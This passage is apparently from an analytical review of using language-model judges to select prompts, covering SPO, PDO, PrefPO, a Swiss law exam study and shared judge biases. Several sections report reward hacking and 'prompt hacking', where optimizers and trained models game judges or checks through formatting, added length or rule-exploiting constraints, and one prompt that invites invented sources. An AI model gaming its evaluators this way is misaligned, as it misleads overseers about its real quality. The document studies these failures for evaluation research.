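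Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt, which asks only whether the two answers are equivalent, and hasn't seen the problem again. That is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because the old one had failed in only one run out of 16. At that rate, the old prompt would produce 30 clean runs in a row about 14% of the time.

This layout appeared only after hundreds of training steps, but someone writing a prompt could ask for headings and a "Key context" section in one sentence. The reformatting results suggest that such a prompt might have raised this judge's scores immediately, though Su didn't try one.

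## When have judge-selected prompts also improved on an independent measure?

In the contract system, the judge's pass rate rose by 57 points, but precision didn't change. Some other judge-selected prompts have done better when researchers scored the outputs against known answers, which the judge hadn't seen when it chose the prompt. A judge's preference for headings can't raise this score directly, because only the final answer counts.

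Some studies use a judge to guide the search but pick the winning prompt with labels (known right answers). This is a much easier test for the judge than choosing the winner itself.

### Three questions and no answers

*Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SPO, a method that gives its judge very little information. In each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the best prompt so far and its outputs, then writes a new version. GPT-4o-mini answers three questions using the new prompt. GPT-4o-mini is also the judge. It compares the old and new answers four times, in random order, and picks the set that better meets a short description of the task. This description can include an answer template but not the correct answers. After ten rounds, the prompt the judge prefers is tested without further selection.

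The search began with an instruction to think step by step. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Starting prompt | Best of four handwritten prompts | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| AGIEval-MATH (hard mathematics) | 256 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 46.1 |
| LIAR (true and false public statements) | 461 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 67.1 |
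| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 150 | 77.8 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| Navigate (following directions) | 200 | 89.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 |

SPO beat its starting prompt on all five benchmarks, by 3.4 points on average, and scored about the same as the best of five optimizers that used labels. Most of the gains are small for tests of this size. On GPQA, 2 points is about four questions, and the standard error of a score is about 3.5 points. Only the gain on Navigate is clearly larger than chance variation.

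In Navigate, the task model must determine whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point. The winning prompt had the model set up coordinates and update its position after every step, which is a sound method, not just an appealing style. But Xiang and colleagues also used Navigate to decide how many questions the judge should see, so this result may be slightly inflated.

The winning mathematics prompt asked for the "shortest valid solution" and told the model to skip detailed explanations, so this judge was not selecting for padding.

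A stronger judge didn't always help. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, scored 68.2 with the winning Navigate prompt, about the same as with the starting prompt. Haiku scored 82.0 with the prompt chosen by either of two weaker judges. The paper gives two different Haiku scores, 82.0 and 89.7, for what should be the same combination of models, so some of the gap between judges may be noise or a reporting error.

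### A tournament between prompts

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test on 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems with fixed answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 20 candidate prompts, answered questions under them and judged the answers in pairs. As judge, it had to pick the correct answer when the two differed and the better-reasoned one when they agreed.

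If $\mu(i,j)$ is the chance that prompt $i$ beats prompt $j$ on a question, the method (PDO) ranks prompts by

$$C(i) = \left|\{\,j \neq i : \mu(i,j) > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}\right|$$

which is the number of rivals that prompt $i$ beats more than half the time. To save comparisons, PDO records the wins for each pair and draws a random win rate that fits the record, so the draws vary widely for pairs that have rarely met. It picks a prompt that beats the most rivals in the draw, then an opponent that might still beat it. Each search ran for 30 rounds of 25 comparisons. After rounds 10 and 20, PDO replaced the ten worst prompts with variations on the best three.

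The judge alone chose the winner. Separately, Wu and colleagues used labels to pick from the same pools of candidates the prompt that was most accurate on the development questions. The table shows test accuracy for some of the tasks, in percent, averaged over ten runs. Each run tested the prompt on half of a task's questions, or about 125 for most tasks.

| Task | No prompt | Chosen by the judge | Chosen with labels |
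|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Lies (who is telling the truth) | 76.6 | 94.2 | 97.9 |
| Geometric Shapes | 43.4 | 59.8 | 71.2 |
| Tracking five shuffled objects | 69.5 | 79.6 | 84.7 |
| Hyperbaton (adjective order) | 90.0 | 91.0 | 94.8 |
| Navigate | 86.9 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 73.9 | 71.1 | 73.3 |

The judge's chosen prompt did better than using no prompt on 14 of the 16 tasks. The typical gain was between 2 and 3 points, but four tasks gained more than 10. This is the best evidence so far that a judge can pick prompts that improve the work, because the judge chose without using labels and many tasks improved.

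A judge can also miss much better prompts. On Geometric Shapes, which asks what shape a piece of drawing code produces, the best prompts in the pool scored about 28 points higher than no prompt, but the judge's choice scored only 16 points higher. When two answers differed, Llama picked the correct one only 59% of the time on this task, compared with 85% on Web of Lies. In a pool of 20 prompts for Geometric Shapes, its top choice stayed between sixth and eighth place in true accuracy. A simulated judge that always picked the more accurate prompt found the best one by round four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the correct answer 87% of the time on the same task and led the search to better prompts.

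Wu and colleagues also ran SPO, and it did much worse than in its own paper. It scored 87.4% on Navigate, about the same as no prompt, and scored lower than no prompt on at least half of the 16 tasks. It did beat PDO on Geometric Shapes, with 65.0%. These results deserve some caution because PDO is Wu and colleagues' own method, and they had Llama write SPO's prompts instead of Claude. Still, SPO gained much less reliably with these models than with the ones in its own paper, where it improved on all five benchmarks.

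### When labels pick the winner

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) tested another method based on paired comparisons, with GPT-4o as the task model and GPT-5 as both judge and optimizer. On nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the judge read two prompts' answers to the same 50 questions, without seeing the prompts themselves, then chose the better set and explained why. GPT-5 then rewrote the losing prompt. The judge saw the correct answers in one version of the experiment but not in the other.

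After 15 rounds, both versions used a labelled validation set to pick the final prompt, so "no labels" applies only to what the judge saw. The final test used about 100 other questions for most tasks, and the scores are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Average accuracy over nine tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o, three worked examples | 82.9% |
| PrefPO, judge without labels | 83.9% |
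| PrefPO, judge with labels | 87.5% |

When the judge saw no labels, PrefPO beat the plain prompt on every task, by an average of 12.6 points. But it beat a prompt with three worked examples by only 1 point, and one of its two starting prompts already included an instruction to think step by step. The final step used labels to choose the most accurate of 17 prompts, which would produce some gain even if the judge's preferences were random. Comparing PrefPO with a run that used random preferences and the same final step would show how much the judge contributed.

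On one task, working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, the version with labels reached 81.8% and the version without them reached 67.7%. Increasing the number of training questions from 5 to 50 didn't improve results for the judge without labels. Singhal and colleagues suggest this was probably because it couldn't distinguish better answers from worse ones.

### Prompts that game a mechanical check

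Singhal and colleagues also used IFEval, a benchmark of requests with rules that a program can check, such as "at least 300 words". They kept the 148 requests on which GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 tries, and ran a separate search to improve each one. The judge received two outputs and a written list of the rules. They then used the program's results to choose the final prompt, taking the first one whose outputs passed all 20 times if there was one.

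PrefPO found such a prompt for 82.4% of the requests. This figure probably flatters the method, since the 20 runs that picked a prompt also appear to be the ones that count. Suppose a request passes 90% of the time and 16 rewrites change nothing. If the runs are independent, each rewrite passes all 20 with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, and the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-0.9^{20})^{16} \approx 0.87$$

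The average pass rate is harder to raise by luck. It was 91.5% after optimization, compared with 39.9% for a single run of the original requests, so most of the improvement is probably real.

Singhal and colleagues then looked for "prompt hacking", which they define as adding restrictions on structure or format that the rules don't require. GPT-4.1 voted three times on each prompt. For comparison, they included a version of PrefPO that asks for minimal edits, and TextGrad, an optimizer that repeatedly revises one prompt in response to written criticism.

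| Prompt | All 20 outputs passed | Flagged as hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 0%, by definition | 12.8% |
| PrefPO, minimal edits | 75.7% | 31% |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 37.2% |
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 85.8% |

Only a language model did the flagging, and it flagged about one in eight of the untouched requests, so the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute rates.

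One TextGrad prompt changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Unlike with the contract preamble, an answer with 65 sentences does follow the rule. TextGrad also banned apostrophes, quotation marks and contractions from an entire poem about two people in a coffee shop, to make sure it ended with one required sentence. The poem would pass the check but might well be worse in ways the program doesn't check.

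### Turning a vague goal into a checklist

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, try to make open-ended work easier to judge by breaking the request into parts. Their system, MADE, improves the output itself (a program, a chart or a piece of text) rather than a reusable prompt.

One model first turns the request into $k$ specific requirements. "Make a good chart" might become "the chart is a scatter plot" and "the chart has a title". GPT-4o then marks each requirement $v_i$ as met (1) or not met (0), explains the failures, and the output's score is

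$$g(v) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i$$

MADE works with four outputs at a time. In each of three rounds, it keeps the best output and revises the better half using the explanations.

A checklist gives a judge less room to reward general charm. The shop's judge could give a point for stating the 30-day rule, but a warm closing line would earn no points unless warmth was on the list. A false promise about a parcel would also lose no points unless the list ruled it out. The judge can still get an item wrong, as some judges did when they passed their own failed code in tests by Pombal and colleagues.

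MADE's reported gains are large. On DevAI, a set of software projects, it met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for the strongest rival system. On the hard part of InfoBench, which tests complicated instructions, 95% of its answers met every constraint, compared with 72% for a single attempt by GPT-4.1-nano. MADE had many more attempts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's choices.

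These gains are also less independent than they look. MADE's own judge produced the final scores on two other benchmarks, one for reasoning and one for charts. It is unclear from the definitions of the DevAI and InfoBench measures who or what decided whether a requirement had been met. If GPT-4o also decided this, the 95% is another judge score, and the search was designed to raise it.

The evidence for label-free prompt optimizers has a similar gap on open-ended tasks. Xiang and colleagues tested SPO's prompts on writing, role play and humanities questions, using GPT-4o to choose between answers. Wu and colleagues tested PDO on real search queries, using Llama 3.3 to score the answers against references written by people, but the same model had also guided the prompt search. PDO still scored higher than SPO when other models later rescored some of the answers, but those were also language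 models.

Wu and colleagues ran one small check with people. Ten volunteers compared PDO's and SPO's answers to 20 questions on which Llama had scored the two answers differently. On average, 87% of the volunteers preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher. This supports Llama's scoring when its scores differ, but it doesn't measure how often people prefer PDO's answers overall.

### Do checkable answers leave less room for appeal?

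In the earlier markdown example, a judge's bias outweighed accuracy because most comparisons didn't involve a mistake. How much bias that takes depends on how well the judge can spot a right answer. Suppose a judge compares prompts X and Y on many questions with right answers. Let $A_X$ and $A_Y$ be their accuracies, $d$ the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, and $q$ the chance that the judge then picks the right answer. On the remaining questions correctness can't decide, so let $s$ be the judge's bias score for X's style there. X's win rate minus its loss rate is

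$$(2q-1)(A_X-A_Y) + (1-d)s$$

Suppose X is 10 points more accurate than the other prompt, and exactly one of the two is right on 20% of questions. If the judge is 59% accurate, as Llama was on Geometric Shapes, the first term is only 0.018, and a bias score of −0.023 against X's style cancels it. The bias score needed to cancel the first term is −0.093 for a judge that is 87% accurate and −0.125 for a perfect judge. Four of the five judges in Soumik's markdown test had bias scores of 0.40 or more, so a right answer by itself gives little protection against a judge's style bias.

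PDO's judge seems to have done well partly because its preferences in reasoning were a useful guide to accuracy. Wu and colleagues took pairs of prompts with known accuracies and looked at questions that both prompts got right. On most tasks, the judge still tended to prefer the more accurate prompt. Its preferences were less consistent on Geometric Shapes and a translation task, and those searches did worse. Giving verdicts on reasoning less weight, with 0.7 of a win for the winner and 0.3 for the loser, often led the search to better prompts sooner. Wu and colleagues also warn that PDO may favour styles that its judge happens to prefer.

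This suggests that it matters most whether the judge can work out the right answer. An answer key helps the researchers, but not a judge that never sees it.

Commey used mechanical checks instead of judges to compare five versions of the prompts for two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each version was tested on 30 cases in each of three tasks. Stricter instructions about output format helped both models extract data, while generic rules sometimes hurt performance when the models had to answer from documents and cite them. Qwen's sharp drop, described earlier, was the worst result. The 30 cases are variations on a smaller handwritten set, so they provide less evidence than 30 unrelated cases would. The results still show that reasonable-sounding advice can help with one task and hurt performance on another. Since no judge chose between the versions, we can't tell whether a judge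 would have kept the harmful advice.

The benchmark successes also don't show that judges do better on checkable tasks than on open-ended ones, because researchers could confirm those gains only with an answer key. Comparing the two would require running the same judge and optimizer on both kinds of task and having people rate the open-ended results.

Even scoring against an answer key checks only part of an output. SPO's winning prompt for LIAR instructs the task model, GPT-4o-mini, to list key facts "with source" before deciding whether a statement is true, although it apparently had no sources to consult. The prompt raised the score by 1.7 points, but the score covers only the final verdicts, so it would be the same if every source were invented.

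## Does a gain under a second judge show real improvement?

Most open-ended work has no answer key, so a developer can check a judge-selected prompt by having a different model score its outputs. Cross-judge transfer is how much of the gain remains under that second judge. If the gain disappears, the first judge was probably rewarding something specific to that judge, but a gain that remains is harder to interpret.

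### Two judges and a law exam

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer in both directions. It used open-ended Swiss law exam questions from *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes professors' model answers.

They optimized prompts for four task models with ProTeGi, which they adapted in two ways. Legal answers aren't simply right or wrong, so the optimizer criticized answers that scored lower than the original prompt's answers to the same questions. It also carried only the best prompt into the next round. Each search ran for six rounds, with 60 questions for writing edits and 240 for choosing among them. Each task model also served as its own optimizer.

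Each task model had one prompt search judged by Qwen3-32B and one judged by DeepSeek-V3. Both judges followed the same written instructions, but Qwen3-32B gave higher scores, so Elganayni and colleagues call it lenient and DeepSeek-V3 strict. Both judges then scored the winning prompts on 2,541 new questions. The table shows gains over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

| Task model | Strict judge scores its own prompt | Strict judge scores the lenient judge's prompt | Lenient judge scores its own prompt | Lenient judge scores the strict judge's prompt |
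|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +3.40 | +7.17 | +5.45 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.79 | +3.50 | +4.20 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +4.72 | +3.92 | +6.51 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +5.97 | +12.06 | +6.74 | +5.77 |

Every gain carried over to some extent. For three of the four task models, the strict judge scored the lenient judge's prompt higher than the one from its own search. The lead for Qwen3-32B is only about one standard error, but the leads for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-235B are 3.8 and 6.1 points.

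These results are the best argument that the prompts improved the legal work. A scoring bias peculiar to Qwen3-32B can't raise DeepSeek-V3's scores, let alone raise them by more than the search that used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge did.

### How the judges' comments shaped the prompts

The strict judge mostly criticized answers for including things they should have left out. Its prompts therefore accumulated restrictions, such as "Exclude unmentioned factual elements", and rules that fit only a few questions. The prompt for Qwen3-32B, for example, includes an instruction about the tax treatment of general partnerships.

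The lenient judge commented more often on omissions, and its prompts gave the task model ways to organize an answer. The prompt for gpt-oss-20b has the model decide whether a question concerns Swiss law, a comparison between legal systems, or history and philosophy, and its next heading is "Choose an Appropriate Structure".

Elganayni and colleagues recommend optimizing with a lenient judge. They argue that it rewards a wider range of good answers, including the kinds a strict judge rewards, so a search guided by it can find generally useful instructions. They say a strict judge's comments lead to prompts that overfit particular cases.

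The prompts partly support this explanation, but the lenient judge's prompt for Qwen3-32B also has narrow rules, including one about notaries' duties. With only one judge of each kind, the effect of leniency can't be separated from the other differences between Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. Each combination of judge and task model also had only one search, so chance in what the optimizer wrote may account for some of the differences.

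The two judges' scales also differ slightly. Under the original prompt, the strict judge's scores for the four task models span 16.7 points, and the lenient judge's span 12.3. The same improvement may therefore earn more points from the strict judge, which would exaggerate the asymmetry. The difference in scale can't explain why the strict judge scored the lenient judge's prompts higher than its own, since that comparison uses only the strict judge's scores.

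That preference suggests that the comments mattered more than the scores. The strict judge would probably have selected the lenient judge's prompts for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-235B if its own search had produced them, given how it scored them on the test questions.

### Shared bias and private bias

The earlier model of a judge score had one term, $B$, for biased appeal. (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same division into true quality, bias and noise.) With two judges, $B$ has two parts. Let $C$ be the shared bias, the extra points that both judges give for the same useless traits, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be each judge's private bias. With enough test questions for luck to average out, the gains under the two judges are

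$$G_1 = \Delta Q + \Delta C + \Delta P_1, \qquad G_2 = \Delta Q + \Delta C + \Delta P_2$$

Selection by the first judge favours prompts with a high $P_1$. If the private biases are unrelated, $\Delta P_2$ will be around zero on average, so the second judge's gain is roughly quality plus shared bias. Suppose a prompt gains 5 points under the judge that selected it and 3 under another. Any of these splits would produce those numbers:

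| Change in quality | Change in shared bias | Change in first judge's private bias | Gain under first judge | Gain under second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0 | +2 | 5 | 3 |
| +1 | +2 | +2 | 5 | 3 |
| −1 | +4 | +2 | 5 | 3 |

In all three cases, 60% of the gain transfers to the second judge, but in the last one the outputs get worse. The middle row has the same proportions as the earlier example with ten candidates, if shared bias accounts for half of the variance in appeal.

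A gain that fails to transfer to a second judge may still reflect a real improvement. If the second judge scores responses with numbered headings lower and the new prompt asks for such headings, $\Delta P_2$ is negative and can hide the improvement. $\Delta P_2$ can also be positive by chance, which is one possible reason for the 12-point gain in the legal study.

Researchers who train models against a judge often use a second judge as a check too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. The gap widens as a bias found only in the training judge grows, but it does not reveal a growing bias that both judges share, because that raises both scores together. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge "is not ground truth".

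### How often do judges make the same mistakes?

If judges' errors were unrelated, a shared bias would be unlikely. Several recent studies have found that they are far from unrelated.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

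In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) directly measured the errors of nine judges, including Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always fall on the same items. Judges from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than other pairs.

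If two judges are each wrong on a share $p$ of items and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then when one is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too is

$$p + \rho(1-p)$$

Kohli's judges were wrong on about 32% of items. At that error rate, the formula predicts that a second judge would repeat 59% of the first judge's mistakes and catch only about two in five. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

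Newer and more accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent of each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Each judge was wrong on only 7% to 9% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which implies that when one judge was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. The errors of such models and those of small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models chose the worse answer in about a third of pairs.

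These figures can't be used in the split above, because judges can also make the same mistake when a question is hard or when they lack the same fact, and neither is a preference for useless traits. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the overlap, though. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each pair was for the small models, the correlation among leading models hardly changed on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

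How much two judges' preferences overlap probably varies by trait. Four of the five judges in Soumik's tests strongly favoured markdown, so a gain from formatting would often transfer to a second judge. They disagreed more about length. The legal study's judges, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, were not among the five, so Soumik's results don't show whether those two share a preference for long answers.

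### When the bias is in the instructions

Two judges can also share a bias because they follow the same rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check answers against the same criteria.

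When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the scores it gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. By the end of the medical run, all three panel members rejected 65% of the criteria GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, up from 39% early in training. Comparing its scores with the panel's revealed a bias that the panel did not share.

A stronger training judge, gpt-oss-120b, produced gains that did transfer. On the medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. But without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

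About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should contain, so adding material was the easiest way to raise a score. Judges from three companies rewarded added material because they all used the same rubric. The comparison without the rubric isn't ground truth either, since language models made it. The experiment also changed a model's weights rather than its prompt. It still shows that a gain can transfer to three other judges and then reverse when their instructions change.

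A second judge may share the first judge's errors even if it is a different kind of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a cheaper, faster kind of scoring model and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such model's confident errors. Possible causes include reading the rubric too literally, similar training and a reluctance to give top marks, but the data couldn't show which were responsible.

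### How much of the legal gain could be shared bias?

The judges in the legal study used the same instructions, which Fan and colleagues tuned to reward answers that follow the structure of the professors' model answers and to penalize false citations. Rewarding structure is sensible when marking a law exam, but it means that a prompt that asks for a standard legal outline could raise the scores from both judges even if the analysis under the headings didn't improve.

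Elganayni and colleagues reviewed the ten questions with the largest gains to see whether the legal work had improved. The original answers were weak, and the new ones were more detailed and legally plausible. In one case, the original prompt had restricted the model's choice of law too much, and the new prompt let it reach the right answer. That is a real improvement, and a restrictive prompt could cause the same problem on many other questions.

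Ten of 2,541 questions is a small sample, and choosing those with the largest gains favours questions on which the original prompt happened to produce an unusually bad answer. All ten improved answers were also longer. The judges' comments sometimes mentioned the wordiness, but no points were taken off for it. The original prompt had asked for a "concise, clear legal analysis", so some of the gain may have come from dropping the request for concision. A fuller answer may deserve more marks, but the study didn't control for length or have experts grade the answers blind.

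Length alone does not easily explain the largest gain, 12.06 points, because the prompt behind it tells Qwen3-235B to avoid "unnecessary elaboration", although models often write at length even when told not to. Of the two prompts for gpt-oss-120b, the strict judge's asks for a concise answer and the lenient judge's asks for a comprehensive one. The strict judge scored the concise prompt 0.8 points higher, while the lenient judge scored the comprehensive prompt 3.3 points higher. If the answers followed those instructions, the preference for fuller answers may be partly specific to Qwen3-32B, but this is only tentative without the answers' lengths.

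Self-preference doesn't seem to have driven the results. Qwen3-32B judged its own answers in one search, and its gain there was the smallest of the four under the lenient judge. But Qwen3-32B also gained least under DeepSeek-V3, so it may have been harder to improve.

One instruction looks more like a sign that both judges overlook the same fault. The lenient judge's prompt for gpt-oss-20b includes an instruction to write in German, while the original prompt asked for the language of the question, which is sometimes English. Scores rose in both languages. Either the model ignored the instruction, or neither judge penalized answers in the wrong language very much.

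The benchmark's own validation doesn't settle whether such a gain is real. Fan and colleagues had three legal experts independently score 50 answers. On 34 to 37 of them, depending on which expert was left out, the lowest score from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 was closer to the other two experts' average than the left-out expert's score was. But nobody had yet optimized prompts against these judges, so the answers didn't contain whatever such a search might exploit. Among single judges, only proprietary models and very large reasoning models consistently did better than the experts. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 did so as a pair, when the lower score counted, but the searches in the table used each one alone.

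### A comparison that would settle it

Legal experts could answer the question by grading three answers to each exam question, all from the same task model:

- **Original:** an answer under the original prompt.
- **Long original:** an answer under the same prompt, except that it asks for a fuller answer instead of a concise one. The researchers would generate several and keep the one closest in length to the optimized answer, without looking at the content.
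- **Optimized:** an answer under the lenient judge's prompt.

The questions should be a random sample from the test set that covers both languages and all areas of law. Two graders with Swiss law degrees would read each answer beside the professor's model answer, in random order and in the same plain layout, without knowing which prompt produced it. They should give an overall mark from 0 to 10 and separate marks for facts, citations and analysis. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed lawyers gave the same three marks to five models' answers to 87 questions.

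Fifty questions would be too few. The transfer gains to the strict judge were 3.5 to 12.1 points out of 100, or about 0.35 to 1.2 on a 10-point scale, while two of LEXam's experts differed by 1.95 points on average over the same answer. Suppose the difference between two answers' marks, averaged over both graders, has a standard deviation of 2.5. Detecting a true gain of 0.5 four times out of five would then take about

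$$\left(\frac{2.8 \times 2.5}{0.5}\right)^2 = 196$$

questions. Detecting a gain of 0.35 would take 400. It makes sense to start with gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-235B, which had the largest transfer gains.

| Experts' marks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Optimized beats both others | The prompt improved the legal work by more than its length |
| Optimized and long original tie, and both beat the original | Fuller answers were better, and asking for them would have been enough |
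| Optimized is no better than the original | Both judges rewarded something that the experts didn't value |

Both judges should score the same answers. If the researchers first use ordinary answers to convert the judges' scores to the experts' scale, they can directly estimate how much of the strict judge's gain is real improvement and how much is bias. $\Delta Q$ is how much higher the experts score the optimized answers than the originals. Subtracting it from the strict judge's gain leaves the effect of the bias both judges share, plus any gain or loss from biases specific to the strict judge.

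## How can prompt selection be kept on the task?

Expert grading is too expensive to use on every candidate prompt. A developer can instead try to make the judge less biased, change how its verdicts are turned into a score, or let something other than the judge reject a prompt. Most tests of these remedies use a fixed set of answers. A prompt search is a harder test because the optimizer can find whatever weakness the remedy leaves.

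### Changing the judge

The simplest remedy is to warn the judge about a bias. Yin and colleagues added a description of one bias to the judge's instructions, saying, for example, that citations don't make an answer correct and that a plain answer may be right. They also tried self-critique, in which the judge gives a verdict, checks it for signs of a named bias, and then decides again. The table gives the percentage of right answers the judge chose with ordinary instructions, with a warning and after self-critique, in that order.

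| Judge | Invented authority | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |

Warnings worked well against invented citations, but with formatting all three judges got worse by two to four answers out of 500. Self-critique helped in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, though many of the gains are small and the paper reports no significance tests.

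These tests can miss overcorrection. In the authority test, the citations always accompany the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100%. A warning might therefore replace one bias with its opposite without lowering the score, and an optimizer would then learn to remove genuine sources. Detecting this would require pairs in which the right answer has a real citation.

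Soumik compared broader strategies, including one in which the judge reasons step by step before giving its verdict. A combined strategy adds scores on five criteria, runs the comparison in both orders and records a tie if the two verdicts differ. The table shows how often each judge matched the human label on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially attractive in some way.

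| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

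With 20 comparisons on MT-Bench, about one would look significant by chance. Soumik corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on. After the correction, the combined strategy's gains for Claude and Gemini Flash are still significant, but its gain for Llama is not.

Claude's gain from reasoning alone is significant after correction for multiple comparisons in the paper's abstract, but not in its discussion, probably because Soumik ran two statistical tests. The corrected threshold for the third-smallest p-value is 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. One test gave a p-value of 0.0009, which is below the threshold, and the other gave 0.004, which is above it.

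The combined strategy did badly on LLMBar with three judges, partly because reversing the order turned some correct verdicts into ties. I expect a late round of a prompt search to resemble LLMBar more than MT-Bench, since the candidates may have acquired superficial appeal by then. Reasoning alone never lowered agreement on either benchmark. It also reduced the markdown bias score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro. But it made GPT-4o favour longer answers, as described earlier, so a developer who adopts it has to measure the judge's biases again.

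Rewriting the rubric may improve a judge less than changing the order of its output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes six rounds of work on a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of its 54 repository ratings exactly matched the reference, and its average error in points.

| Round | Version of the instructions | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
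| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscriptions left open | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

A language model writes its output in order, so a judge that gives the score first may use the rationale to defend it. In round 6, the judge gave the rationale first, with no change to the rubric, and exact agreement rose to 51.9%, from 46.3% with the original rubric. The paper reports a gain of 9.3 points, but it measures that gain from round 5, the worst round.

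The difference between 25 and 28 repositories is weak evidence. Even if the new order corrected three ratings and made none worse, the two-sided p-value would be 0.25. Engineers had scored only 15 of the repositories, and a model tuned to match them labelled the other 39. The judge's instructions also seem to have been overfitted, because the version that matched 51.9% of ratings overall had matched 80% on a 15-repository tuning subset. Still, the new order takes almost no effort to try, and Soumik's results also favour reasoning before the verdict.

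All of these repairs work best against a known bias. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly criticizes fixes for reward models, which usually require someone to identify the misleading trait in advance, or are applied once without monitoring later optimization. Yin and colleagues found that asking Claude to look for "any systematic bias" was nearly as effective as naming the bias. For length, though, the general critique added only 4 correct answers out of 500, compared with 23 for the critique that named length. The general critique probably also would have missed a preference for triple spaces.

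### Changing the score

A developer can correct the judge's score without changing the judge. The adjustment by Dubois and colleagues does this for length. In the earlier example with ten candidates, appeal had a variance of 4. If length accounts for half of that variance and the adjustment removes it perfectly, the expected gain in quality rises from 0.63 points to 0.77. The winning candidate is still expected to gain 1.54 points of appeal unrelated to length.

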